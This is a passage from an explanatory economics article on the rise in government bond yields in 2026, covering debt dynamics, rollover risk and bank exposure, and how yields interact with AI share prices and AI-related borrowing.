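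The remaining buyers also respond more to price. IMF staff put investment funds, foreign investors and households in this group, and found they hold at least half the government debt of the United States, the euro area, Japan and the United Kingdom. IMF officials said at the April press briefing that nonbanks, including hedge funds, had become major buyers in recent years (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). Pension funds and insurers have traditionally been steadier buyers, because they need long bonds to match the pensions and claims they will pay decades from now. The IMF's grouping is rough, since a foreign central bank that holds bonds as reserves may care much less about price than a hedge fund.

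If price-sensitive buyers will take an extra $100 billion of bonds for each 0.1 percentage point rise in yields, then $200 billion of additional borrowing raises yields by 0.2 points. If they become nervous and will take only $50 billion for each 0.1 point rise, the same borrowing raises yields by 0.4 points. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that reliance on these buyers and shrinking central bank holdings could make yields more volatile.

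In principle, these investors should also limit a sell-off, because a high enough yield makes bonds attractive, but they may wait a long time before buying. When the US thirty-year yield passed 5.61%, Michael Cloherty, a strategist at the bank CIBC, told reporters that long bonds looked cheap by historical standards, but said of the big value buyers, "We've been waiting for more than a month and they're absent." US yields fell during October, so some buyers evidently found those prices attractive.

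### Evidence from bond auctions

Governments sell most new bonds at auctions, which are a good time to observe demand because a large quantity reaches the market at once. IMF staff measured how much the US ten-year yield changed on the days of bond auctions. The 90th-percentile change, which is larger than the changes on nine out of ten such days, rose from 6 basis points (0.06 percentage points) in 2020–22 to 11 basis points from 2023 to early 2026. A change of 11 basis points moves the price of a typical ten-year bond by roughly 90 cents per $100.

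The bid-to-cover ratio, which divides total bids by the amount on sale, averaged about 2.5 at auctions of thirty-year bonds in 2015–19, in 2020–22 and from 2023. The staff concluded that investors would still buy the same quantity of bonds relative to the size of the sale, but now wanted a higher yield.

This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The staff did not adjust the yield movements for the level of interest rates, which differed greatly between the two periods. In 2020 and 2021 the Federal Reserve held its policy rate near zero and bought huge quantities of bonds, which would have kept yields steady whether or not there was an auction. Comparing auction days with other days would show whether auctions have become more disruptive or yields now move more every day. The bid-to-cover ratio is also an imperfect measure because it counts low bids with little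 chance of success as well as serious ones.

### How easily bonds trade

A market is liquid if investors can buy or sell large amounts quickly without moving the price much. One measure of liquidity is the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a bond. Another is how far each bond's yield is from a smooth curve through the yields of bonds with similar maturities. When trading is easy, investors buy bonds that look cheap and sell those that look expensive, which keeps most yields close to the curve. Large deviations suggest that traders lack the money or confidence to do this.

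The October GFSR found that liquidity differed among the major markets. It had improved in the euro area and the United Kingdom, where yields lay closer to the curve. In the United States, dealers' price gaps, deviations from the curve and expected volatility all indicated good liquidity in recent months. In Japan, liquidity had continued to worsen. The Bank of Japan used to hold the ten-year yield close to a target by buying as many bonds as necessary. It has since dropped that policy and begun to raise interest rates, so yields move more. Dealers have widened their price gaps, especially on long bonds, to protect themselves against sudden losses.

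Yields reached their highest levels in decades in the United States and Europe while investors could still trade normally. A breakdown in trading is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise there. It is more likely that investors had changed their minds about what bonds were worth. But a market that is liquid in calm conditions may not stay liquid in a panic. In March 2020, the US Treasury market went from normal trading to severe disruption within weeks, and the Federal Reserve had to buy bonds on a vast scale. IMF staff warned that hedge funds' trades in government bonds still involve enough leverage to cause a disorderly sell-off.

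### Return to normal or fiscal stress

Yields of around 5% are unusual only by recent standards. The Straits Times notes that before the low-rate years of the financial crisis and the pandemic, US thirty-year yields had long been at or above their September level. Vamvakidis and Wu accept that yields may be returning to pre-crisis levels, and that stronger-than-expected growth explains part of the rise in some countries.

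Growth can raise yields without any loss of confidence in governments. If companies expect AI to make new investments more profitable, they will pay more to borrow. Households that expect higher incomes may save less. Both increase the interest rate that balances saving and investment. Dabla-Norris and Valdes list stronger investment demand and higher expected growth linked to AI among the causes of the rise, alongside oil prices, persistent inflation and public finances. In *GLOBAL MARKET CALL* on 4 October, Yardeni (2026) attributed the worldwide rise mostly to growth, except in countries with the weakest public finances, where investors were charging extra for fiscal risk.

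In several large economies, though, the pattern of the rise fits fiscal worries better. Capital Economics, a research consultancy, found that yields had risen most in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Italy, where it considered fiscal risks greatest. In most cases long-term yields had risen more than short-term ones, which implies that a larger term premium contributed. But in Japan yields had risen across maturities, as they would if investors mainly expected the central bank to keep raising rates. Capital Economics still concluded that this was not yet a bond market crisis.

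The clearest comparison is between France and Germany, which share a currency and a central bank. Expected short-term rates are the same for both, so a difference between their yields must come from something else, such as default risk or ease of trading. In the week before 25 October, according to Yardeni, France's ten-year yield jumped by 0.24 percentage points while Germany's fell. Neither global growth nor the European Central Bank's plans can easily explain that. On 8 December France still paid 1.27 points more than Germany and 0.29 points more than Italy. Italy has more debt than France relative to the size of its economy, so investors were evidently considering more than the amount of debt, perhaps including whether each government could agree on a credible budget.

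Both explanations can be right, because growth and inflation account well for the part of the rise that most countries shared, while fiscal risk better explains the differences between countries. The yields of the early 2000s would cost most large governments more today, because they owe far more relative to the size of their economies.

Future data could help distinguish between the explanations. If the war ends and oil prices fall, investors should expect lower policy rates, and two-year yields should drop. If thirty-year yields stay high anyway, inflation from the war would no longer explain them well. Higher growth still could, but then forecasts of output and tax revenue should also improve. If yields jump after news of extra spending and fall after a credible plan to reduce deficits, that would point to fiscal risk. So would a currency that weakens while yields rise, because higher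 yields normally attract foreign money. In September 2022, for example, the pound fell as British yields rose sharply, after the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them.

### What could push yields higher

Inflation is the most immediate danger. The IMF assumes that tankers will return to the Strait of Hormuz by March 2027. If they don't, energy could stay expensive long enough to affect wages, and investors would have to raise their forecasts of policy rates for several years instead of one or two. In the example above, two more years of policy rates at 4.5% would add 0.3 percentage points to the ten-year yield, even if the term premium did not change.

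A budget shock would raise yields mainly through the term premium. Governments may borrow more to protect households from energy bills, to pay for defense or to support a weak economy. Budget and inflation shocks can easily occur together, because expensive energy raises inflation and creates pressure for public spending.

A rise in yields in one large bond market could also spread to others. Many investors hold bonds from several governments, and when yields rise on US or French bonds, these investors will want higher yields on the rest. Dabla-Norris and Valdes warn that higher yields in major economies can worsen debt problems elsewhere, including in some countries whose own budgets have not changed.

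Governments have tried to avoid the high cost of long bonds by borrowing for shorter periods. Over the three years to early 2026, the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and euro area governments cut the average maturity of their new debt by 0.1 to 2.6 years. This reduces the supply of long bonds, which helps hold down long-term yields, but it also adds to rollover risk. If a government's interest bill rises quickly and investors demand a higher yield in response, the shift to shorter debt can end up making all its borrowing more expensive.

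## How higher yields weaken public finances

Higher yields raise the interest a government pays, but the harm depends partly on how fast its economy grows. Economists therefore measure public debt against gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. If debt and GDP both double, the ratio of debt to GDP stays the same, and the government has roughly twice the income to pay twice the interest.

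### The debt equation

The standard equation is:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) − primary balance

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of GDP, including inflation. The primary balance is next year's, as a share of that year's GDP. Interest adds to the debt, while GDP growth makes the debt smaller relative to the economy.

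A country with a GDP of $1,000 billion and the same amount of debt has a debt ratio of 100%. If GDP grows by 4% to $1,040 billion, the debt can grow by $40 billion without changing the ratio. At an average interest rate of 3%, the government owes $30 billion in interest and can run a primary deficit of $10 billion, or about 1% of GDP. At 5%, it owes $50 billion and needs a primary surplus of $10 billion to keep the ratio at 100%. The government therefore has to raise taxes or cut spending by about 2% of GDP to offset the two-point rise in its interest rate.

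If the government keeps its primary deficit at 1% of GDP instead, its debt rises to about 102% of GDP after a year and 120% after ten. The adjustment needed to keep the ratio steady would be half as large for a country with debt at 50% of GDP and twice as large for one with debt at 200%. Rodrigo Valdes, head of the IMF's fiscal department, said in Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) that higher interest calls for "a bigger primary result, just to stabilize debt".

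In April 2026, IMF staff forecast that world public debt would rise from about 94% of GDP in 2025 to 102% in 2031. In an average year, interest would add 3.1 percentage points to the ratio and primary deficits 1.9, while real growth would subtract 2.4 and inflation 2.6. Other changes, such as debts that governments take over from state companies, would add 1.4. The ratio would not rise if governments balanced their primary budgets and these other changes stayed small, because growth and inflation together would more than offset the interest. Higher yields shrink that margin by increasing the interest governments owe.

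### Why the cost arrives slowly

Most government bonds pay fixed coupons, so r adjusts to a change in yields only gradually, as the government replaces old debt. Suppose one-sixth of the debt matures each year, and yields rise by two percentage points and stay there. Then r is about a third of a point higher in the first year, one point higher in the third and two points higher in the sixth. If debt equals 100% of GDP, the extra interest costs about 0.3% of GDP in the first year and 2% a year from the sixth.

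This delay gives a government time to adjust its budget, but interest costs can keep rising long after yields stop rising. A government that sold a ten-year bond at 1% in 2016 and replaces it at 4% in 2026 pays three percentage points more in interest, even if yields haven't moved all year. Dabla-Norris and Valdes report that the IMF expects the average interest cost of government borrowing to rise by 1.4 points, from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% in 2031. The ten-year yields of the G7 countries rose by almost as much in seven months of 2026.

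Japan has benefited most clearly from the delay. Inflation has raised its GDP in money terms, which immediately lowers all its debt relative to GDP. But r has risen only gradually, because the government has borrowed for long periods. In April, IMF staff expected Japan's debt ratio to fall by about 14 percentage points by 2031, even though its deficit would widen. The benefit will fade as Japan replaces its old debt with new debt at higher interest rates.

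Other governments can't count on inflation to help their finances in the same way. When expensive energy causes inflation, households and companies have less real income, which weakens tax revenue. IMF staff judged that in oil-importing countries, higher interest rates and slower growth would probably outweigh the help from inflation.

### Short-term borrowing and rollover risk

Higher yields raise a government's interest costs sooner when more of its debt is short-term. AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the debt of the G7 countries and Spain now matures within a year. At that share, a two-point rise in both short and long yields adds about 0.6 points to r in the first year, nearly twice as much as in the example above.

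Since the pandemic, the US Treasury has added almost $5 trillion of Treasury bills, which mature within a year. The bills usually cost the Treasury less than long bonds, but it has to keep replacing them at whatever rate investors ask.

Frequent refinancing also makes a government more vulnerable to a loss of investor confidence. Suppose a government has debt of 100% of GDP and a deficit of 5%. If 10% of its debt matures this year, it must sell bonds worth 15% of GDP, but if 30% matures, it must sell bonds worth 35%. Confident lenders might accept 4% interest, which the government can afford. If lenders fear default and demand 10%, the extra interest on the larger amount is 2.1% of GDP a year, which makes default more likely, so their fear can help cause it.

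A central bank can stop such a panic by buying the bonds, provided the government borrows in the country's own currency, but it will hesitate if inflation is already too high.

IMF staff modelled how the maturity and amount of a government's debt combine to affect its finances when borrowing costs rise. They raised the cost of short-term borrowing by two percentage points. A year later, the ratio of debt to GDP had risen by 1.1 points in a country with debt at 60% of GDP, mostly in long-term bonds, and by 5.4 points in a country with debt at 100% of GDP, mostly short-term, whose lenders were already worried about whether it could refinance maturing debt.

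The second case is extreme because 80% of that country's debt was short-term. Two extra percentage points of interest on that short-term debt would cost only about 1.6% of GDP, so most of the increase must come from other effects, such as a weaker economy and the extra premium that nervous lenders want. The model is better evidence for the direction of the IMF's argument than for what would happen to any actual government.

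Some evidence also comes from real economies. *Public debt and monetary policy transmission*, a BIS paper, studies how unexpected changes in euro area interest rates affected advanced and emerging European economies from 2001 to 2020. Its results suggest that budgets and refinancing needs respond more to central bank rates when debt maturities are very short.

### The loop between deficits and yields

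A higher interest bill widens the deficit unless the government raises taxes or cuts other spending. The government then has to sell more bonds, and investors may want a larger term premium to hold them. If they do, yields rise again and add to the next interest bill. This is one of the feedback loops that worry the IMF.

Simple arithmetic shows when the loop dies out. Suppose debt equals 100% of GDP, and each extra 1% of GDP on the deficit raises yields by 0.2 points. An initial one-point rise in yields eventually costs 1% of GDP in interest, which raises yields by another 0.2 points. That costs a further 0.2% of GDP and raises yields by 0.04 points, and so on. The total comes to 1.25 points:

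total rise in yields = initial rise / (1 − d × k)

Here d is the debt ratio, written as 1 for 100%, and k is the rise in yields, in percentage points, for each 1% of GDP added to the deficit. If k is 0.5, the total rise is two points. If d × k reaches 1, each round of yield increases is as large as the one before, and yields keep rising until something else changes.

These values of k are only illustrations, and the real value isn't fixed. Investors may ignore a wider deficit in a country with little debt but react strongly to the same deficit in a country with a lot of debt. The formula also leaves out the time that refinancing takes and the debt that builds up in the meantime.

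The loop can stop at the first step if investors expect the government to offset the extra interest, because they have no reason to ask for a larger premium. The loop is also weak when faster growth has pushed yields up. If the interest rate and the growth rate both rise by a percentage point, the primary balance that keeps debt steady hardly changes, and the government gains at first because growth affects the whole debt ratio immediately.

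Higher yields are most dangerous when debt is high, much of it matures soon, and the government can't agree on a budget. The IMF said in October that interest rates on government debt now exceed expected nominal growth in a number of countries, according to AsiaOne. In those countries, the ratio of debt to GDP rises even if the budget balances before interest payments.

Central banks may be unable to help because inflation is still above target. High government debt can also make inflation harder to control. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* explains that when a central bank raises rates, a heavily indebted government pays more interest to bondholders, who then have more to spend. Their extra spending partly offsets the effect of higher rates on demand. If the central bank then has to keep rates high for longer, the government's interest bill grows further.

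An AI correction could strengthen the loop by slowing growth and reducing tax revenue. In April, IMF staff's central forecast for world public debt in 2028 was about 99% of GDP, and they estimated a 5% chance that it would exceed 117% without a new shock. In a scenario where US share prices fell 20%, technology investment weakened and credit tightened worldwide, that 117% threshold rose by 2.4 percentage points. The increase was largest for advanced economies, at 3.5 points.

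Parts of the loop are already visible, since interest costs, deficits and term premiums have all risen. But yields in most large markets have eased since October, which suggests that each rise in yields is not yet causing another of the same size.

### How much governments owe

The October Fiscal Monitor projects that world public debt will exceed 100% of GDP by 2030, a level last reached just after the Second World War. Dabla-Norris and Valdes estimate the world's primary deficit at about 3.3% of GDP in 2026. Governments would have to cut it to 2.6% to hold the debt ratio steady, and they would need another cut of similar size in later years because debt is still rising.

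In April, the IMF had estimated the primary deficit at only 2.2% of GDP. Valdes told reporters in October that budget results were worse than the IMF had expected in April, although a revision this large could also reflect changes in the data. Part of the deficit comes from energy subsidies and tax cuts. Valdes estimated, in comments to Xinhua, that these cost governments about 0.5% of GDP on average.

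The country projections below date from April 2026, before yields reached their highest levels:

| Percent of GDP | Debt, 2026 | Debt, 2031 | Total deficit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 95.3 | 102.3 | 5.2 |
| United States | 125.8 | 142.1 | 7.5 |
| China | 106.9 | 126.8 | 8.2 |
| Japan | 204.4 | 192.8 | 2.0 |
| Italy | 138.4 | 136.1 | 2.8 |
| France | 118.4 | 120.7 | 4.9 |
| United Kingdom | 103.6 | 102.6 | 3.9 |

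These figures are for gross debt. After subtracting governments' financial assets, the IMF put debt at about 134% of GDP in Japan and about 99% in the United States.

The United States and China account for most of the expected increase in world debt. The typical country is in a much better position, although its average debt rises from 48% of GDP in 2014–19 to 53% in 2024–29.

US interest payments came to 4.3% of GDP in 2025, well over half of the total deficit. In April, IMF staff expected them to approach 5% of GDP by 2031. By October, Dabla-Norris and Valdes were projecting 5.7%, about as much as the country expects to spend on Social Security, its public pension program. AsiaOne gives 5.3%, nearly double the pre-pandemic share. The April forecast assumed that long-term US interest rates would not rise, but IMF staff warned that high debt could push them up and make the outlook worse.

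With debt at 126% of GDP and nominal growth of 4%, the United States could keep its debt ratio steady with a total deficit of about 4.8% of GDP, including interest. The IMF expected deficits of more than 7% every year through 2031. China's deficit is larger, but its growth is expected to stay above its interest rate, so its debt is rising mainly because of primary deficits of 6% to 7% of GDP.

### Emerging and low-income countries

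Most poorer countries owe less relative to GDP. In April, the IMF projected that debt in 2026 would be 58.5% of GDP in emerging markets other than China and 47.2% in low-income countries. These governments can still have more trouble paying, because many collect little tax and owe part of their debt in foreign currency.

Low-income countries collected only 11.3% of GDP in taxes in 2025. Interest now takes more than 15% of that revenue, up from about 9% in 2011–19, which leaves less for schools and hospitals. Yet their debt ratio is falling, because inflation and real growth have kept nominal GDP growth well above the interest rate on their debt. A stable or falling debt ratio therefore does not show that a government can comfortably afford its debt.

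Many low-income countries have some protection from the bond market. Foreign governments and international institutions held about half of their public debt in 2022–23, as Wezel, Barrail and Dehmej found in *The Sovereign-Bank Nexus in Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2026). These lenders often charge less than private investors. But aid is shrinking, and IMF staff reported that some countries had been unable to replace it.

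Foreign-currency debt adds a risk that the debt equation leaves out. Suppose a country has debt of 60% of GDP, half of it in dollars, and its currency loses a fifth of its value. Each dollar now costs 25% more in local money, so the debt rises to 67.5% of GDP without any new borrowing. Higher US yields can cause a currency to fall like this by drawing investors' money into dollars.

US yields also directly affect borrowing costs abroad. IMF staff measured how bonds in 66 economies responded, between 1998 and early 2020, to news that the US Treasury would sell more debt than investors expected. When that news raised the US ten-year yield by one basis point, foreign ten-year yields rose by 0.8 to 0.9 basis points. The response was stronger in countries where foreigners held more of the government's debt. These were small movements around bond auctions, so if US yields rose by a whole percentage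 point, foreign yields might not rise in the same proportion.

Emerging markets could still borrow fairly easily in October 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu noted that emerging-market yields had risen but that spreads, the extra yield these countries pay compared with advanced economies, were still narrow. Narrow spreads offer limited protection, because borrowing costs still rise when US yields do. A government that pays three percentage points more than the United States pays 7% when the US yield is 4%, and 8% when it is 5%.

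Governments with weak credit ratings faced much harder conditions. In 2025, those rated B, well below investment grade, sold bonds worth about a third of what they sold in 2017. The average maturity of their new bonds had fallen from 16 years to eight, so they will have to borrow again sooner. IMF staff found that worsening financial conditions in the United States widen emerging-market spreads about four times as much as a similar improvement narrows them.

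### Banks that lend to their own governments

When foreign lenders charge high rates or won't lend, governments often borrow from local banks. Economists call the resulting link between government and bank finances the sovereign-bank nexus. A fall in government bond prices can weaken the banks, and a government that has to rescue its banks adds to its own debt. The October WEO's discussion of risks includes this link in emerging and developing economies.

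Wezel and colleagues measured banks' loans to governments and state companies, plus their holdings of those borrowers' bonds, across about 150 countries. In advanced economies, these claims have stayed at about 5% to 7% of bank assets since 2005. In emerging markets they rose from 14% before the pandemic to 17% in 2020, and in low-income countries they rose from 15% to about 18% by 2024. The averages for sub-Saharan Africa and for the Middle East and Central Asia were both 22%. In Pakistan, Egypt and Algeria, the share was above 50%.

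If a bank has $100 of assets, including $50 of government bonds, and $10 of capital to absorb losses, a 10% fall in the value of the bonds would wipe out $5, or half its capital. A bank in an advanced economy with $6 of government bonds would lose only 60 cents. Accounting rules often let banks ignore a fall in price if they plan to hold a bond until it matures, but a bank has to take the loss if withdrawals force it to sell.

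Banks hold so much government debt partly because it is easy to sell in normal times, they can use it as security for loans from the central bank, and regulators often require little or no capital against it. Wezel and colleagues found no broad evidence that governments force banks to buy it. But where the state owns much of the banking system, banks' holdings rose noticeably when the government had more debt to refinance, which suggests some official influence.

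Borrowing from local banks can make a government safer in the short run, because they usually lend in local currency and are less likely than foreign investors to pull out at the first bad news. But the banks may then have less to lend to businesses, and in a debt crisis the government can't reduce what it owes them without damaging them. Wezel and colleagues calculated that even a moderate cut in the value of domestic government debt could leave several banking systems short of capital, including some whose reported capital ratios look strong.

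## How bond yields and AI share prices affect each other

The yields that determine a government's interest bill also influence what investors will pay for AI shares. Heavy borrowing by AI companies during the boom can in turn affect yields, as can a loss of tax revenue if the boom ends. Economists are fairly confident about how yields affect AI share prices. The reverse effect is harder to predict, because a fall in AI share prices could push yields up or down.

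### Why higher yields lower the value of AI shares

Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that higher yields could raise discount rates and depress the value of other assets, including AI-related ones. In June, the BIS had similarly warned that overvalued assets could fall sharply if interest rates rose or returns on AI disappointed, according to *全球金融体系的脆弱性或接近临界点* (2026), an article from the Chinese magazine Caijing.

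AI shares would lose more value than most if bond yields rose, because investors buy them largely for profits they expect many years from now. An investor who wants a return of 8% a year will pay about $21.50 today for a profit of $100 in twenty years. One who wants 9% will pay about $17.80, or 17% less. If the same profit is only two years away, the difference is less than 2%. Thirty-year bonds are sensitive to interest rates for the same reason.

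The valuation formula used earlier, next year's profit / (discount rate − growth rate), gives the effect on a company's whole value:

| Company | Value at 8% | Value at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $10 billion next year, grows 2% a year | $167 billion | $143 billion | −14% |
| Earns $10 billion next year, grows 5% a year | $333 billion | $250 billion | −25% |
| Earns nothing for ten years, then $10 billion, growing 5% a year | $154 billion | $106 billion | −32% |

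At a discount rate of 8%, profits more than ten years away make up about 75% of the value of the company growing by 5% a year and about 56% of the value of the company growing by 2%.

The company with no profit for ten years is an extreme version of an AI developer. Jason Wu told Yicai, in an interview published on 23 October, that the chip and hardware makers at the center of the industry were earning a lot, while OpenAI and Anthropic were still using up large amounts of cash. By this arithmetic, higher yields would most hurt the companies that also depend most on new money from investors.

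### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to a permanent rise in the discount rate. If investors expect the rate to be 9% for three years and then return to 8%, the company growing by 5% loses less than 3% of its value instead of 25%. An oil shock that keeps policy rates high for a few years should therefore hurt AI shares much less than a lasting rise in the term premium.

The effect on share prices also depends on why yields have risen. If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, the discount rate and the company's growth rate may both rise by a percentage point. The gap between them would then stay the same, and so would the company's value. Higher inflation can have a similar effect if companies can raise their prices. But expensive energy raises a data center's costs, and its owner may be unable to pass them on.

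The discount rate for shares does not have to move one-for-one with government bond yields, because investors may accept a smaller reward for risk when they feel confident. In 1994 the US ten-year yield rose by about two percentage points, yet the S&P 500 ended the year only slightly lower. Wu cited 1993–94 and 2003–05 as periods when rising global interest rates hurt emerging markets and risky assets without causing serious trouble in the financial system. He was less confident that the system would avoid such trouble again, because public debt is now much higher.

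The formula becomes unreliable when growth is close to the discount rate. For a company growing by 7% a year, raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% would halve the value, but no company can grow faster than the economy forever. Analysts usually assume several years of fast growth followed by slower growth, which gives smaller losses.

Some evidence from October 2026 suggests that AI shares respond to interest rates. Yicai reports that one release of US inflation data set off steep falls in US and Asian shares in the middle of the month. Inflation data contain no news about AI sales, so the shares most likely fell because investors expected higher interest rates.

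Larger movements are harder to explain. On 22 October the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 6.7% to more than 26% below its late-June high. A drop of that size is similar to the loss in the table, and government bond yields reached their highest levels in decades between those dates. But yields had also risen sharply in March, and chip shares still rose to their June high. Investors were worried about the profitability of AI developers as well as borrowing costs, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

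### Dearer loans for data centers

Higher yields can also reduce AI companies' profits by making data centers more expensive to finance. Suppose a developer borrows $800 million to build a data center that costs $1 billion and earns $80 million a year before interest. At an interest rate of 6%, the developer pays $48 million in interest and keeps $32 million, a return of 16% on its own $200 million. At 8%, it keeps $16 million, a return of 8%. If government bonds pay 5% with far less risk, the developer may decide not to build, in which case a chip maker loses an order.

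Bonds issued by AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell in the week of the IMF meetings. Two Australian data center companies postponed selling shares to the public, citing volatile markets. The largest companies, known as hyperscalers, are better protected. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said they had entered the boom with plenty of cash. Higher yields may therefore hurt indebted companies first, and hyperscalers and chip makers later, as they lose customers.

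### When AI companies and governments compete for money

The GFSR says the recent surge in AI-related debt may compete with government bonds for buyers. If a pension fund with $10 billion to invest in long bonds spends $1 billion on a hyperscaler's bonds, it has only $9 billion left for government bonds. If many funds do this, governments have to offer a higher yield to sell the same amount.

Government borrowing is far larger than AI borrowing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, estimates that its members' central governments borrowed $17 trillion in 2025 and will borrow $18 trillion in 2026. Technology companies and AI developers had borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars by mid-October, according to *IMF全球金融稳定报告* (2026), an ifeng article. Even $500 billion would be less than 3% of the OECD's estimate for 2026. The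 US Treasury borrowed more than $100 billion a week in October, according to Pringle's *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (2026), so it would have needed less than five weeks to borrow $500 billion.

This comparison understates the competition because much government borrowing is short-term debt that governments repeatedly replace, while AI companies mostly sell long bonds. When yields rise by a percentage point, $100 billion of thirty-year bonds loses as much value as about $800 billion of two-year bonds. AI bonds therefore use up a lot of the limit that some investors set on their exposure to interest rates.

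The increase in borrowing also matters more for yields than the total, because investors were already financing the old level. The OECD expects governments and companies together to borrow $29 trillion from markets in 2026, $4 trillion more than in 2024. If AI companies account for $400 billion of that increase, they account for about a tenth of it. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026) predicts that AI and defense spending will increase market borrowing further.

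There is little evidence that AI borrowing has raised government bond yields. Marc Seidner, an investment chief at the bond fund manager PIMCO, said that AI bonds were numerous enough to compete with government bonds but were not yet the main reason for higher yields. Wu told Yicai that energy prices explained more than half of the rise in yields since the war began, and that uncertainty about public finances explained part of the rest. The average G7 yield rose by a little over one percentage point between February and September, which leaves roughly half a point for fiscal worries, faster growth and AI borrowing combined. AI bonds have probably added much less than that. The IMF also found that bond markets had so far absorbed the extra debt without significant disruption, according to Hedgeweek.

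Bond sales account for only part of the AI industry's demand for money. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centers and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. For comparison, the IMF expected a US government deficit of 7.5% of GDP in 2026. Companies will pay for many of the data centers from their own profits, but a hyperscaler that spends $50 billion of cash on chips can no longer hold that money in Treasury bills or return it to shareholders who might have bought bonds.

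In theory, a successful AI boom could raise bond yields and so reduce the value of AI shares. In a similar IMF scenario from October, AI fulfills its promise, but chip makers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before productivity does. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, was more optimistic. He said in October that AI could expand what the economy can produce without necessarily raising inflation, although he allowed for difficulties in the short run.

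A fall in AI share prices would reverse this pressure. Companies would cancel data centers and sell fewer bonds, leaving investors with more money to lend to governments, which is one reason to expect yields to fall.

### How an AI correction would reduce tax revenue

In standard economics, the losses of wealth and investment that Vamvakidis described would also reduce tax revenue. Companies that earn less owe less tax on profits, investors owe less on capital gains, and governments collect less tax on wages and sales when people lose work or spend less.

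Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* (2026) reports that US companies' pre-tax profits rose by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year during the boom. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on that increase would be about $250 billion. The government has probably collected much less, because US law lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment in the year they buy it. In a correction, a hyperscaler that stopped buying chips would lose this deduction and might pay more tax for a while, even as the chip maker paid less.

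Revenue from capital gains taxes can fall much faster. According to US Treasury figures, it dropped from about $127 billion in 2000 to about $49 billion in 2002, after the internet boom ended, although the main rate on long-term gains stayed at 20%. Many investors had no gains left to report, and those with large losses could use those losses to reduce their taxes for years afterward.

Total federal revenue fell from about 20% of GDP in 2000 to about 16% in 2003. Lower capital gains taxes directly account for only about a fifth of that. A recession, weaker profits and the tax cuts Congress passed from 2001 also contributed, so the whole decline is a poor guide to the cost of a share price crash. The revenue loss from another crash could be smaller if pension funds and foreigners, who usually pay no US tax on their gains, own more of the shares. But the US government had a budget surplus and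 debt of little more than half of GDP in 2000, while in 2026 it has a large deficit and debt of about 126% of GDP.

A common rule of thumb is that shareholders spend three cents less each year for every dollar they lose. A 20% drop in US share prices would erase wealth equal to about 45% of annual GDP, so by that rule spending would fall by about 1.4% of GDP. The effect within the United States would be smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares.

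Cuts in AI investment would reduce demand further, though part of the loss would fall on the countries that supply the equipment. South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, and Japan's were a fifth higher. Japan is particularly exposed because its debt is about twice its GDP. A one-point fall in growth adds about two points to its debt ratio, compared with half a point in a country with debt at 50% of GDP.

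The debt equation combines these effects. A country in roughly the US position, with debt at 126% of GDP, an average interest rate of 3.5%, nominal growth of 4% and a primary deficit of 3% of GDP, would have debt of 128.4% of GDP after a year. If an AI correction reduced growth to 2.5% and widened the primary deficit to 4% of GDP, debt would reach 131.2% instead. Slower growth accounts for about 1.8 points of the difference, and the wider deficit for one point.

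Governments might then want to spend more to support the economy. In April, IMF staff warned that "market discipline" could prevent heavily indebted governments from doing so, because investors would demand higher yields to finance the extra spending.

### Falling yields as a source of relief

In earlier crashes, borrowing usually became cheaper for governments with good credit. Investors sold shares and bought government bonds, which raised bond prices and lowered yields. During the internet crash, the US ten-year yield fell from more than 6% in early 2000 to less than 4% in late 2002. The Federal Reserve contributed by cutting its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001.

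Lower yields also limit falls in share prices. At a discount rate of 8%, a company loses a quarter of its value when its expected growth falls from 5% to 4%. If the discount rate also falls to 7%, the company loses nothing, because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate is still three percentage points. In practice, lower yields rarely offset the whole loss, because frightened investors want a larger extra return for owning shares rather than bonds, so the discount rate for shares falls by less than bond yields.

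If investors behave as they did in 2000–02, an AI correction should therefore make a sharp rise in yields less likely. The IMF's evidence gives reason to doubt that they will. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, found that share and bond prices tended to move in opposite directions from 2000 until about the end of 2019. Since then, shares and bonds have increasingly fallen together in sharp sell-offs, when investors most need one to offset the other.

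Over a longer period, *When bonds stop hedging equities*, from the insurer Allianz, finds a correlation of +0.77 between shares and bonds since mid-2022. Correlation runs from −1, when two things move in exactly opposite ways, to +1, when they move exactly in step. The paper finds no comparable episode of similar length in the past 25 years. It attributes this one to uncertain government policy as well as inflation. If that is right, the old relationship might not return when inflation falls.

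World share prices fell by 8% between February 2026 and the IMF's April report, and long-term government bonds also lost value. The dollar rose over the same period, so at least some investors still wanted the safety of dollars, even as the price of long-term US debt fell.

### Why the kind of shock matters

Bonds usually gain value when weak demand hurts shares, but the two can fall together when scarce energy raises inflation. The San Francisco Fed's *Financial Markets, Oil Prices, and Supply-Side Risks* (2026) uses the relationship between shares and bonds to judge which kind of shock worries investors. For two decades investors mainly feared changes in demand, but the relationship between shares and bonds recently reversed, which suggests they now fear disruptions to supply. A change in the relationship between shares and oil prices supports this reading.

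In research described in UChicago Harris' *Why stocks and bonds are moving together again*, the economist Carolin Pflueger similarly concludes that bonds are more likely to offset losses on shares when strong demand causes inflation, and that both can fall when supply disruptions cause it. If investors trust a central bank to control inflation without a long period of high rates, long-term bonds should lose less value in a supply shock.

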